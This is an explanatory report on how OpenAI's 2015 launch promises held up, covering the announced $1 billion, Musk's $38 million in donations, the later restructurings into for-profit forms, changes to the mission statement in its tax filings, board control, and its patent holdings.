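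MIT Technology Review presented OpenAI as a rare practical attempt to deal with the dangers of superintelligent AI by building AI "that won't leave humans behind". The founders did talk about those dangers, but in the launch post they announced a general AI laboratory and described no research specifically on safety. Popular Science was more sceptical than the others. It reported that the group had united to keep AI open, "so they say", and that its members "claim to have garnered" a billion dollars.

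Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly who studies the ethics of automation, was sceptical about the mission. In a press article of 15 December, part of which the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) reproduced, he asked "who gets to define what the good outcome is?" He noted that some of the backers were known for libertarian views that the public might not share. He also doubted that removing the profit motive would be enough to stop things going wrong. Higginbotham similarly complained that the group had plenty of technology celebrities but no policymakers or consumer advocates, and Lashinsky repeated the complaint with approval.

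Altman's answer to Levy suggests a partial reply to Lin. If everybody had AI, people could use it for their own ends, and OpenAI would not need to decide what was good for them. But that reply depends on the broad promise in the interview, which OpenAI did not make in the launch post.

| Claim | Where it appears | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will strongly encourage researchers to publish | Launch post | OpenAI |
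| OpenAI will share any patents | Launch post | OpenAI |
| AI should be an extension of individual human will | Launch post and interview | OpenAI; Musk, in Slate Star Codex |
| Anything OpenAI develops will be available to everyone | Interview | Altman, in Slate Star Codex |
| People who build on the work need not share their changes | Interview | Altman, in Slate Star Codex |
| Many AIs will stop the occasional bad actor | Interview | Altman, in Slate Star Codex |
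| The patents will be royalty-free | Paraphrase only | Levy, in pbokelly |
| The research is for non-commercial uses | Paraphrase only | Lashinsky |
| Technology giants are investing $1 billion | Paraphrase only | Higginbotham |

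## Was there a billion dollars?

In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that its nine funders together "have committed $1 billion", though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that at first. By the end of 2020, the non-profit had received about $133 million in donations, or 13% of the announced figure.

The $1 billion in OpenAI's announcement covered all nine funders, with Musk listed third, but some later accounts say OpenAI announced a pledge by Musk alone. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), for example, reports that the non-profit said at its launch that Musk had committed to give as much as $1 billion eventually. The mistake is understandable because Musk had privately offered something close to that.

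### Where the figure came from

Altman testified at the 2026 trial that he and Brockman had meant to raise $100 million (Euronews, 2026). On 22 November 2015, Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and that he thought they should announce a $1 billion commitment. "This is real," he added. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." The full message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

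Musk apparently chose the figure by looking at his rivals' spending. He gave no budget or list of pledges totaling a billion dollars, and the collection contains no such list from the 19 days between his message and the launch. The founders may have discussed one by telephone.

The launch post's claim was accurate if Musk's guarantee counts as a commitment. He had promised to make up any shortfall, so the nine funders' commitments would total a billion dollars however little the other eight gave. But there is no good evidence of nine separate pledges adding up to that sum, which is what most readers would have assumed.

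On the witness stand, Musk conceded, "I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars, yes" (*I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars*, 2026). That is a much weaker promise than the one in his e-mail, because "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum.

### How much did Musk give?

OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, asked several times and the judge stepped in before Musk answered, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’* (Mollman, 2023) covered his earlier complaint that a non-profit to which he had given about $100 million had turned into a valuable company. In a deposition before the trial, Musk indicated that the $100 million figure was a mistake.

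The $38 million consisted of quarterly donations and rent for OpenAI's offices, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Lopatto and Robertson reported that Musk put the donations at $5 million a quarter and the rent at $3 million a year. He made his last quarterly donation in May 2017 but kept paying rent until 2020. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) dates the whole $38 million to between December 2015 and May 2017, a range that ends too early if the total includes the later rent. The May 2017 date probably marks only the end of the quarterly donations.

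The quarterly gifts may also have been less regular than they sound. At $5 million a quarter, Musk would have given $20 million in 2016, but the non-profit reported only $13.8 million from all its donors that year. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he gave through an intermediary, so some of the money may have reached OpenAI well after he paid it.

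### Checking the total

Altman testified that Musk supplied 28% of the non-profit's funding from 2015 to 2020 (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). If Musk's $38 million was 28% of the total, the total was about $136 million (38 / 0.28), less than 14% of $1 billion.

In March 2024 OpenAI said it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. These figures suggest a similar total, but not an exact one. The non-profit's yearly Form 990 returns, summarised in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, are more precise.

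| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $30.8 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million | $21.3 million |
| Total | $133.2 million | $107.8 million | |

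Musk's $38 million is 28.5% of $133.2 million, so Altman's figure agrees with the returns apart from rounding. This is weak confirmation, because OpenAI prepared the returns and Altman presumably got his percentage from the same accounts. A charity also does not count the free use of a building as a contribution on Form 990. If Musk paid the landlord directly, part of his $38 million is not included in the $133.2 million, and the non-profit received somewhat more support than the table shows. The difference would be perhaps $10 million, which is small compared with a billion.

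After 2020, donations almost stopped. The non-profit reported contributions of $3,066 in 2021 and $1,611 in 2022. It received $5 million in 2023 and $4,433 in 2024, bringing the nine-year total to $138.2 million.

Musk also testified that he had "provided all of the initial funding", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. Contributions for 2016 and 2017 totaled $47 million. Even if he had given his entire $38 million in those two years, that would be about 81% of the total, and some of his rent payments came later. He may well have been almost the only donor in the first few months, though.

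### What did the other funders give?

The public copy of a charity's Form 990 doesn't have to name its donors, so it is hard to say what the other eight funders gave. A partial answer came out during Altman's testimony. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, which matches its tax return. The major donors were:

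- the Aphorism Foundation, Reid Hoffman's charity;
- Amazon Web Services;
- Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation;
- Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve;
- Fidelity Charitable, which passes on gifts from its account holders;
- Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who also founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Only Hoffman and Amazon Web Services were among the nine funders named in the launch post, although another of the nine could have given through Fidelity Charitable. Hoffman seems to have been especially important, since OpenAI credits him with covering salaries and running costs when Musk withheld money in 2017. Neither the list nor the tax returns show what Altman, Brockman, Livingston, Thiel, Infosys or YC Research gave.

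In a later post about its structure, OpenAI wrote that it had "raised donations in various forms including cash". The released e-mails contain one large offer of computing, but it came from Microsoft, which was not one of the original funders. In September 2016, Microsoft proposed to sell OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million over three years if OpenAI promoted Microsoft's cloud service to other developers. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous". Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement within days, and Musk agreed to go ahead.

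Counting the full $50 million discount as a gift would raise the total to about $183 million, still under a fifth of a billion. That total is generous, because a discount from the list price costs the seller less than its face value if the computers would otherwise have stood idle, and the proposed terms don't show how much computing OpenAI eventually used.

### Why did Musk stop?

Musk testified that he grew concerned about OpenAI's direction around 2017 and started to lose trust in the team. But Altman said that Musk ended the $5 million donations after failing to get his way in talks about a for-profit company, according to The Mendocino Voice. OpenAI was then close to running out of cash. Altman also told the jury that Musk had "abandoned us, not come through on his promises", and that the missing billion left OpenAI with few options.

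The e-mails partly support both men. At 2:08 p.m. on 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed company could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. He told them to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit.

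But by then Musk had made no quarterly donation since May. The next one would have been due around August, while the founders were still negotiating over the company and his control of it. This fits OpenAI's claim that he withheld money in the middle of the talks.

Events after the quarrel also count somewhat against Musk's explanation. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". A day later Shivon Zilis, who was passing messages between Musk and the others, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to keep it too and understood that they would have to guarantee they wouldn't leave. Musk did not resume the quarterly donations. He may not have believed these assurances, which would be understandable after the previous month. By January 2018 he had another reason not to donate, because he thought OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative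 to Google".

Musk testified that he gave more than $10 million after receiving assurances that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. If he meant the assurances of September 2017, nearly all of that must have been rent, since a little over three years at $3 million a year comes to about $10 million. In that case, he kept helping, but mostly by housing a laboratory that badly needed cash. His loss of confidence looks genuine, though it seems to have had at least as much to do with control and OpenAI's prospects as with its charitable status.

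### Who broke the commitment?

The commitment has lapsed in the ordinary sense of the word, although the launch post set no payment dates for donors to miss. Almost eleven years have passed, and donors gave less in the four years after 2020 than in 2016 alone.

OpenAI never published individual amounts, so we can't tell whether donors such as Thiel or Infosys fell short. But the other donors gave about $95 million by 2020, so Musk's guarantee, read literally, came to roughly $905 million, of which he gave $38 million.

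In Musk's defence, a donor can reasonably stop giving to a charity when he no longer trusts the people who run it. It would also be odd to expect him to keep donating after OpenAI took on investors. But OpenAI was still entirely a non-profit in 2017, and his 2015 e-mail did not make the guarantee depend on his having control or on OpenAI keeping up with Google.

Altman and Brockman are partly to blame for the public claim. They had planned to raise a tenth of the sum, and they announced the rest relying largely on Musk's word. If the launch post had said that one funder was guaranteeing most of the money, researchers thinking of joining could have seen how much depended on him.

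### Would a billion have been enough?

OpenAI's forecast that it would spend only a tiny fraction of the billion dollars was roughly right, since the non-profit spent $91.5 million in its first three full years. But it didn't have the rest in reserve. At the end of 2017, its net assets would have covered about three months of spending at that year's rate. A billion dollars would have covered 19 years at the 2018 rate.

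But the founders' plans were growing much faster than that. In July 2017, Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips, which do most of the calculations in deep learning, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially each year, and guessed that AGI would eventually need something under $10 billion of hardware. Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote in January 2018 that DeepMind's operating expenses had been around $250 million in 2016, not counting computing. That was about 22 times OpenAI's total spending in 2016. By December 2018, Musk was telling Brockman and Sutskever that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately", at which rate the full billion would have lasted only months.

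Altman is only partly right to blame the missing pledge. The full billion would probably have delayed OpenAI's search for investors by several years, but it could not have paid for the laboratory he and the others had come to want.

OpenAI might have raised more in donations if it had had several more years. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions in donations if they made a serious effort, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions. Early in 2018 the founders considered and rejected an initial coin offering, in which an organisation raises money by selling a new digital currency. Brockman reported that the people they had spoken to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

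The source of OpenAI's funding affected nearly everything else in the launch post. A laboratory funded by donations loses no income when it publishes a method, shares a patent or gives away a model. Investors who hope for a return need it to have something to sell, and it is hard to charge for something anyone can copy. In January 2018, Brockman still wrote that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit". It took on its first investors about a year later.

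## Did OpenAI stay free of the need for financial return?

OpenAI was free of the need for financial return when it made the claim in 2015, but it no longer is. It was then purely a charity, and its donors could not expect any money back. In 2019 it took on investors and capped their profits, and in October 2025 it removed the caps. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Hardly anyone will cover losses of that size without hoping for a large return. But a charity still appoints the company's directors and holds a large block of its shares, so OpenAI is not quite an ordinary business.

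### From donors to investors

In 2015 OpenAI was a single non-profit, which employed the researchers. Within two years its founders doubted that donations could pay for enough computers, and in the summer of 2017 they discussed setting up a company that could take investment. According to OpenAI's March 2024 account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. The others refused because they thought no individual should have absolute control over OpenAI. The talks collapsed that September. The founders had argued much more about who would run the company and who would stay than about whether OpenAI should have investors.

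OpenAI remained solely a charity for another year and a half. On 11 March 2019, Brockman and Sutskever, who had also signed the launch post, announced a new company, OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). They had decided to "scale much faster than we'd planned when starting OpenAI", and expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. They knew of no legal structure that would let them raise so much while still serving the mission, so they designed one and called it a capped-profit company.

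OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a business in which one partner is in charge and the others share in the profits. The non-profit was in charge, and the investors and employees were the limited partners. The founders tried in several ways to keep the investors' interests in second place:

- The company's main legal duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles.
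- Every investor and employee signed papers, headed by a large purple box, accepting that this duty came first even if it cost them their whole stake.
- Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold a stake at any one time.
- Only directors without a stake could vote where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict, for instance on payouts.

Musk's draft of the launch post said *obligation*, and OpenAI LP could still have claimed to be free of an obligation to generate returns, since its investors had agreed in writing that they might get nothing. The published post claimed to be free of a *need* for return, which was much harder to reconcile with the new company. OpenAI had set up the company because it needed billions of dollars that donors were not giving, and most people with billions to invest want a profit.

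OpenAI at first tried to postpone the need for a financial return. It planned to work only on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. This plan would have given it considerable freedom in practice, whatever its investors hoped for, but OpenAI did not keep to it. It now sells ChatGPT subscriptions, and most of its revenue comes from businesses, according to *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (Perez, 2026).

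### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI limited the returns of its first round of investors to 100 times what they had put in. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything the stake earned beyond that belonged to the non-profit. The table shows the results for different degrees of success, and its last column shows what the same stake would bring if it were ordinary shares.

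| Total return on a $10 million stake | Investor's part under the cap | Non-profit's part under the cap | Investor's part with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million (50 times) | $500 million | Nothing | $500 million |
| $1 billion (100 times) | $1 billion | Nothing | $1 billion |
| $3 billion (300 times) | $1 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| $10 billion (1,000 times) | $1 billion | $9 billion | $10 billion |

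The cap was so high that an investment would have to grow by about 58% a year to reach it in ten years. In nearly every outcome an investor would call a success, the cap made no difference and the non-profit got nothing from that stake. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, which OpenAI was counting on. If it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

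The 100-times limit applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected the multiple to fall in later rounds, as the risk went down. Employees had caps too. The first investors included the venture-capital firm Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. Hoffman was one of the nine funders named in the launch post, so at least one original backer had moved from giving to investing.

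In the 2019 post, OpenAI also committed itself to its mission without promising to keep the cap. It was "hopeful" that the structure would work until it completed the mission, but said it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

### Microsoft, and money with a deadline

Microsoft became by far the most important early investor. It put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2025 and reportedly had a claim on about 49% of the profits, as The Decoder noted. That complicated any later restructuring, because OpenAI could hardly replace everyone's share of the profits with something else unless Microsoft agreed.

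The pressure for such a change increased in late 2024, when OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion. The money would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured into a more conventional company, with no cap on shareholders' profits (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Investors in OpenAI LP had accepted that the mission came first and that their stake might be worth nothing, but a lender is entitled to repayment whether or not that helps the mission. OpenAI had therefore agreed to owe investors money if it kept the structure it had designed to protect itself from them. Even Musk's milder wording no longer fitted, because these terms were a financial obligation.

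OpenAI first planned to separate the non-profit and the company completely. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI wrote that the non-profit would continue to oversee and control the company, and added, "That will not change." This promise covers control, not profit. It is much firmer than anything about structure in the launch post, where the founders said only that they believed theirs was right.

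### Ordinary shares for everyone

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, when the company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the two attorneys general had said they would not oppose the plan, which made it easier for OpenAI to turn a profit.

The caps disappeared. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, investors, employees and the Foundation all now hold regular equity, which gains value in proportion as the company does. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division at closing:

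| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Approximate value in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The last value is calculated from the Foundation's stake, since $130 billion for 26% makes the whole company worth $500 billion. Microsoft's stake was then worth nearly ten times the $13.8 billion that Gioino says it invested. Fortune (2025) reported that under the agreement Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI models that an independent panel had verified. Microsoft lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and the agreement removed long-standing restrictions on raising capital.

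Unlike the other shareholders, the Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares later if certain conditions are met. It pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases with the price above that level. A tenfold rise would make the company worth $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. Like the old cap, the warrant gives the charity something extra if OpenAI succeeds on an enormous scale. OpenAI has published the price condition but not a formula for how many shares the Foundation would receive.

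The ownership table is also more than a year old, and OpenAI has sold many shares since. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In November it raised another $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. It had hoped for up to $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. If both valuations include the new money, and the Foundation neither bought shares nor had any protection against dilution, its stake would have fallen from 26% to an estimated 22%. That would be a smaller share of a much more valuable company, and at the November valuation it would be worth about $275 billion. Employee share awards would lower the percentage a little further.

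### The phrase in the tax returns

The launch post's claim is hard to read as a description of OpenAI in 2015 alone, because OpenAI repeated it in the non-profit's later Form 990 returns. The mission statement in eight consecutive returns, for 2016 to 2023, included the words "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Five of those returns covered years in which OpenAI had outside investors.

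Gioino compared the wording from year to year. Her headline counts six changes, but the returns contain six versions, which makes five changes.

| Return for | What changed | Free of a need for return? |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | First version: "advance digital intelligence" to benefit "humanity as a whole", and "openly share our plans and capabilities" | Yes |
| 2018 and 2019 | OpenAI removed the sentence about building AI as part of a larger community and sharing openly | Yes |
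| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" became "humanity" | Yes |
| 2021 | "Digital intelligence" became "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI would now "develop and responsibly deploy" safe AI instead of helping the world build it | Yes |
| 2022 and 2023 | OpenAI added "safely" before "benefits humanity" | Yes |
| 2024 | One short statement replaced everything: to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | No |

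The word "safely" appeared in OpenAI's filings for only two years, although Gioino's article also claims that every earlier filing contained it. Filings before 2022 mentioned "safe AI technology" instead. In its filing for 2024, OpenAI dropped both expressions, the phrase about financial return, and the goal of spreading AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. This filing came out in November 2025, a month after the restructuring, so OpenAI may well have been fitting its mission statement to the new company.

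The 2024 wording dates back to at least March 2019, when OpenAI said in a post that its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits. The 2024 tax filing includes only the first half of that statement. So OpenAI used two mission statements for about five years. The public one had dropped the claim about financial return by the time investors arrived, while the one in its tax filings kept it.

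OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 shows that the non-profit employed two people that year, spent $2.9 million and had net assets of $21 million. It hardly needed a financial return, so the statement that OpenAI was free of that need may still have been true in the narrowest sense. But OpenAI's for-profit company needed billions. Altman signed the filing on 13 November 2024, at about the time OpenAI was taking the $6.6 billion that could turn into debt.

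But in the same return OpenAI claimed the company's work as the charity's own, listing the launch of GPT-4 and the free version of ChatGPT among the milestones reached "through its control of the OpenAI for-profit entities". If those products count towards the charity's mission, the financial needs of the business that made them should count too. The edits of 2021 and 2022 show that someone was reading the sentence, though an accountant may have copied most of it from one year to the next without anyone at OpenAI thinking much about it.

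Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School who studies non-profit accountability, was the first to notice the 2024 change. He wrote that the new wording and structure "explicitly signal" that profits now come before the safety of OpenAI's products. OpenAI replied that the words had changed "to serve the same goal". The missing word is weak evidence of what OpenAI does from day to day, and OpenAI still writes about safety when it discusses its mission online. Ebrahim's stronger point is that outsiders have less basis for holding the directors accountable if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety.

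### Does a non-profit still control the company?

The OpenAI Foundation legally controls OpenAI Group. It has the sole right to appoint every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time, regardless of how many shares it owns. Gioino's statement that the non-profit "ceded 74% control" therefore confuses ownership with control. The Foundation gave up any claim to about 74% of the shares, but the holders of those shares cannot choose the directors. If more funding rounds reduce the Foundation's percentage, its power to appoint the board should stay the same.

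Critics answer that the Foundation and the company have mostly the same directors. After the restructuring, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman and the chair, Bret Taylor, and seven of the eight also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety and security committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI said that one of the seven would leave the company's board within a year, which would reduce the overlap to six.

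OpenAI says the overlap between the two boards avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and the business moving together. With separate boards, the Foundation's directors would indeed know less about the company and would have to rely on what its managers chose to tell them. But the overlap also makes the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's board a weaker safeguard, because most of the directors have little reason to use it against themselves.

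They also have two sets of duties. As directors of a charity, they must put its purpose first. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they must weigh that purpose along with the interests of shareholders, who may have paid a great deal for their shares. In 2019 the company's main duty was to the Charter and its investors had signed away any right to complain, so a director who wanted to delay a profitable product could point to the purple box. Today the same director has to show that the delay is a reasonable balance, or else argue for it as a member of the Foundation's board. A public benefit corporation has much more room for such decisions than a conventional one, but the director's position is still weaker than it was in 2019.

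The non-profit has conspicuously used its power once, in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman as chief executive. He was back within days. The board had the legal right to remove the most important person in the company, but it could not keep him out when the staff and investors opposed the decision. The company was then worth perhaps a tenth of what it is now and had far fewer investors.

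OpenAI is entitled to claim that a non-profit controls it. Whether the non-profit would overrule the company on something expensive is much less certain.

### Does the company need returns?

OpenAI has said since 2019 that it needs a financial return because of computing costs. The figures for 2026 support this. In the third quarter, the company spent roughly $2.09 for every dollar it took in, on its own adjusted numbers. That was an improvement on the second quarter, when it lost $10.1 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, said the company expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, even though it expected its revenue to triple to $105 billion.

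Donations could not have covered this spending. At $45 billion a year, OpenAI gets through as much money in about 26 hours as the non-profit received in donations up to the end of 2020. The $15 billion it raised in November would last four months. By July it had also committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). That is 13 times its annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion at the end of September, though it will pay over several years.

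OpenAI still has to produce a financial return eventually. Its investors have let it run at a loss for years, as few businesses can, because they expect very large profits in the end. This arguably leaves it less constrained than most companies, and it has spent the money on research and on giving hundreds of millions of people a free product. But the return it needs to produce has grown with each funding round. A new investor who buys at a valuation of $1.25 trillion will make money only if OpenAI becomes worth more than that.

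The need for financial return already affects what OpenAI sells. In February 2026 it began to show advertisements in ChatGPT, an idea Altman had earlier called "unsettling" and a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). By August advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, and OpenAI reportedly expects it to be the main source of revenue growth by 2030 (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). A laboratory with no need for financial return would have had little apparent reason to sell advertising.

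A stock-market listing would add to the pressure for financial return. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed a draft of the document an American company must submit before selling shares to the public. In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*, OpenAI said it had not decided when to list and might wait some time because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". It did not name these plans, but it came close to admitting that public shareholders would limit what it could do.

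*OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. Asked in November whether OpenAI would be ready in 2027, Brockman replied, "I think so. Yes." He also said it would go public when it felt the time was right, so he did not commit to a date.

OpenAI's claim in the launch post that it was free of the need for financial return no longer holds. It has a fair explanation, since a charity living on donations could not have bought the computers that leading laboratories now use. The founders wanted OpenAI to be a leading research institution and to be free of the need for return, and those goals turned out to conflict. OpenAI could have stayed free of that need by accepting a smaller role, perhaps as a research group that studied other people's systems.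 It chose to stay in the lead, and the founders' argument in 2015 gave it some reason to.

### Who receives the returns?

In 2015 OpenAI aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". In October 2025, shareholders other than the Foundation held 74% of the company, and later funding rounds added more shareholders. Asianet Newsable reported that the chipmaker Nvidia has put in about $30 billion and the Japanese investment group SoftBank about $65 billion. Amazon, whose cloud-computing arm was one of the nine funders in 2015, invested in the March round.

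Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, argued that OpenAI's commercial success benefits the public because the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's shares will be worth and the more the charity can spend on good causes. The Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", meaning ways to limit the harm that AI could do. He also wrote that the Foundation now had a direct path to large resources "before AGI arrives".

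The non-profit now holds the same kind of shares as the investors, which is a real advantage over the old structure. Under the caps, investors were paid first, and the non-profit might have waited decades for money that never came. In exchange for the shares, it gave up nearly everything above the caps. If OpenAI had become as valuable as it hoped in 2019, most of the value would have gone to the non-profit under the old structure, and OpenAI's post that year presented this as the goal. With around a quarter of the shares, the Foundation will receive most of the value only if its warrant turns out to be very generous. OpenAI now describes it more modestly, as "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary", which could still mean much less than half.

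Which arrangement is better for the public depends on how well one expects OpenAI to do. If it becomes a successful but conventional technology company, the Foundation gains a lot from the change, because investors' returns might never have reached the caps. If it builds AGI and takes over a large part of the world's economy, the old rules would probably have given the Foundation far more. The launch post was written with something like this second case in mind, where who gets the money matters most.

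The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion on paper, more than any other American charity, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of that, $140.2 billion was in shares and $26.8 billion was in rights to further shares, presumably the warrant.

In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or about one dollar for every $4,000 of its year-end assets. That comparison is a little unfair because it had held the shares for only two months by then. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. At that pace it would take more than 16 years to commit the promised $25 billion.

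Shares in a private company are also hard to turn into cash. To make large grants, the Foundation has to sell some of its shares or find money elsewhere, and a public listing would make selling easier. Its budget now rises and falls with OpenAI's share price, which gives the charity its own financial reason to want the company to be profitable. Its directors would feel this in any decision that set safety against revenue. In 2015, the non-profit was supposed to be the part of OpenAI that did not have to consider financial returns.

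OpenAI has suggested another way to share the returns. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported early talks about giving the US government 5% of the company. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) valued that stake at about $42.6 billion. Altman and his colleagues proposed that the leading American AI companies each put 5% of their shares into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth. The fund might need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether the other companies wanted it. It would belong to the United States, whereas OpenAI wrote in its launch post of benefiting "humanity as a whole".

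## Has OpenAI shared its patents?

OpenAI promised in 2015 that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world". It does not seem to have applied for any of its own until 2022, when it already had investors and was about to release ChatGPT. It has since built a sizeable collection of patents, but has not given the public a general licence to use them. In October 2024 it pledged to use its patents only defensively, with broad exceptions. It doesn't appear to have sued anyone over them.

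### What sharing a patent could mean

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. In return, the owner has to publish a description detailed enough for a specialist to reproduce the invention. So in a thin sense every patent is already shared with the world, and OpenAI must have meant more than that. The launch post could have offered any of these:

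- **Dedication to the public.** The owner gives up the patent for good, and anyone may use the invention as if the patent had expired.
- **A free licence to everyone.** The owner keeps the patent but gives everybody permission to use the invention on written terms. The terms can include conditions, such as ending the licence for anyone who sues the owner.
- **A promise not to sue.** The owner keeps the patent and says it will not enforce it. The value of the promise depends on its wording and on whether a court would hold the owner to it.

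OpenAI chose none of them, and reporters assumed generous terms. The Next Web wrote on launch day that OpenAI would share "all patents it gains". Bhuwalka (2015), in *Non-profit AI research company OpenAI launched*, called the patents "royalty-free", as Levy had, which suggests a free licence.

In 2014 Musk, later OpenAI's co-chair, said Tesla would not assert its patents against "anyone who, in good faith, wants to use our technology". The American law firm MBHB quotes this promise in its 2024 article *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems*. Readers of OpenAI's announcement who knew about Tesla might reasonably have expected Musk to have something similar in mind. A promise not to assert patents would have been the weakest form of sharing, but its only condition would have been good faith.

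### What does OpenAI own?

OpenAI promised to share its patents, "if any", but it seems to have had none of its own for more than six years. The most detailed account of its later holdings is *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) by PatentVest, a company that sells patent services. It divides the holdings by origin as follows, where the priority date is the date an applicant relies on to show that it was first.

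| Origin | Patent families | Earliest priority date | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own applications | 49 | Mid-2022 | Product features |
| Rain, a chip start-up | 16 | 2018 | AI chips |
| Rockset, a database company | 4 | 2018 | Searching large databases |
| Total | 69 | | |

A patent family normally groups all the applications for one invention in different countries, but PatentVest often counted the American and international versions separately. It estimated that the 69 entries covered only about 34 to 36 distinct inventions. *OpenAI Patents* (2026), by another patent-analysis firm, GreyB, lists 75 families containing 140 documents, 46 of them granted. *Openai Opco, LLC*, IPqwery's listing of patent and trademark records, had 171 patent entries in September 2026.

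The records broadly support the claim that OpenAI started patenting late. GreyB's yearly figures include only five applications from before 2022, and 129 of the 140 documents date from 2023 to 2025. PatentVest attributes all the older ones to Rain and Rockset. But the oldest patent in IPqwery's listing, from 2018, is for a "cluster system". Its title doesn't match any of the Rain or Rockset patents that PatentVest describes, so it may well be another purchase.

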